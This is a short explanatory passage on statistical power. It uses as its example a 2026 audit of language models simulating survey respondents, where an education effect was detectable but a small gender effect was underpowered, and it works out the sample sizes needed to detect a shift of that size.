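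The same sample can be large enough for one effect and too small for another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that simulate survey respondents, reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.28 standard deviations with 100 paired observations, or about 0.5 after correcting for the many comparisons. Swapping the simulated respondent's education shifted the answers by 0.59, large enough to detect even after the correction. Swapping gender shifted them by 0.12, and the paper calls this comparison underpowered and treats the result only as an indication of direction.

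Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. If the true shift were 0.12, an estimate from a sample of 100 would have the wrong sign about one time in nine. Detecting a shift of that size would take about 545 paired observations for a single comparison, and more than 1,700 with the paper's correction.
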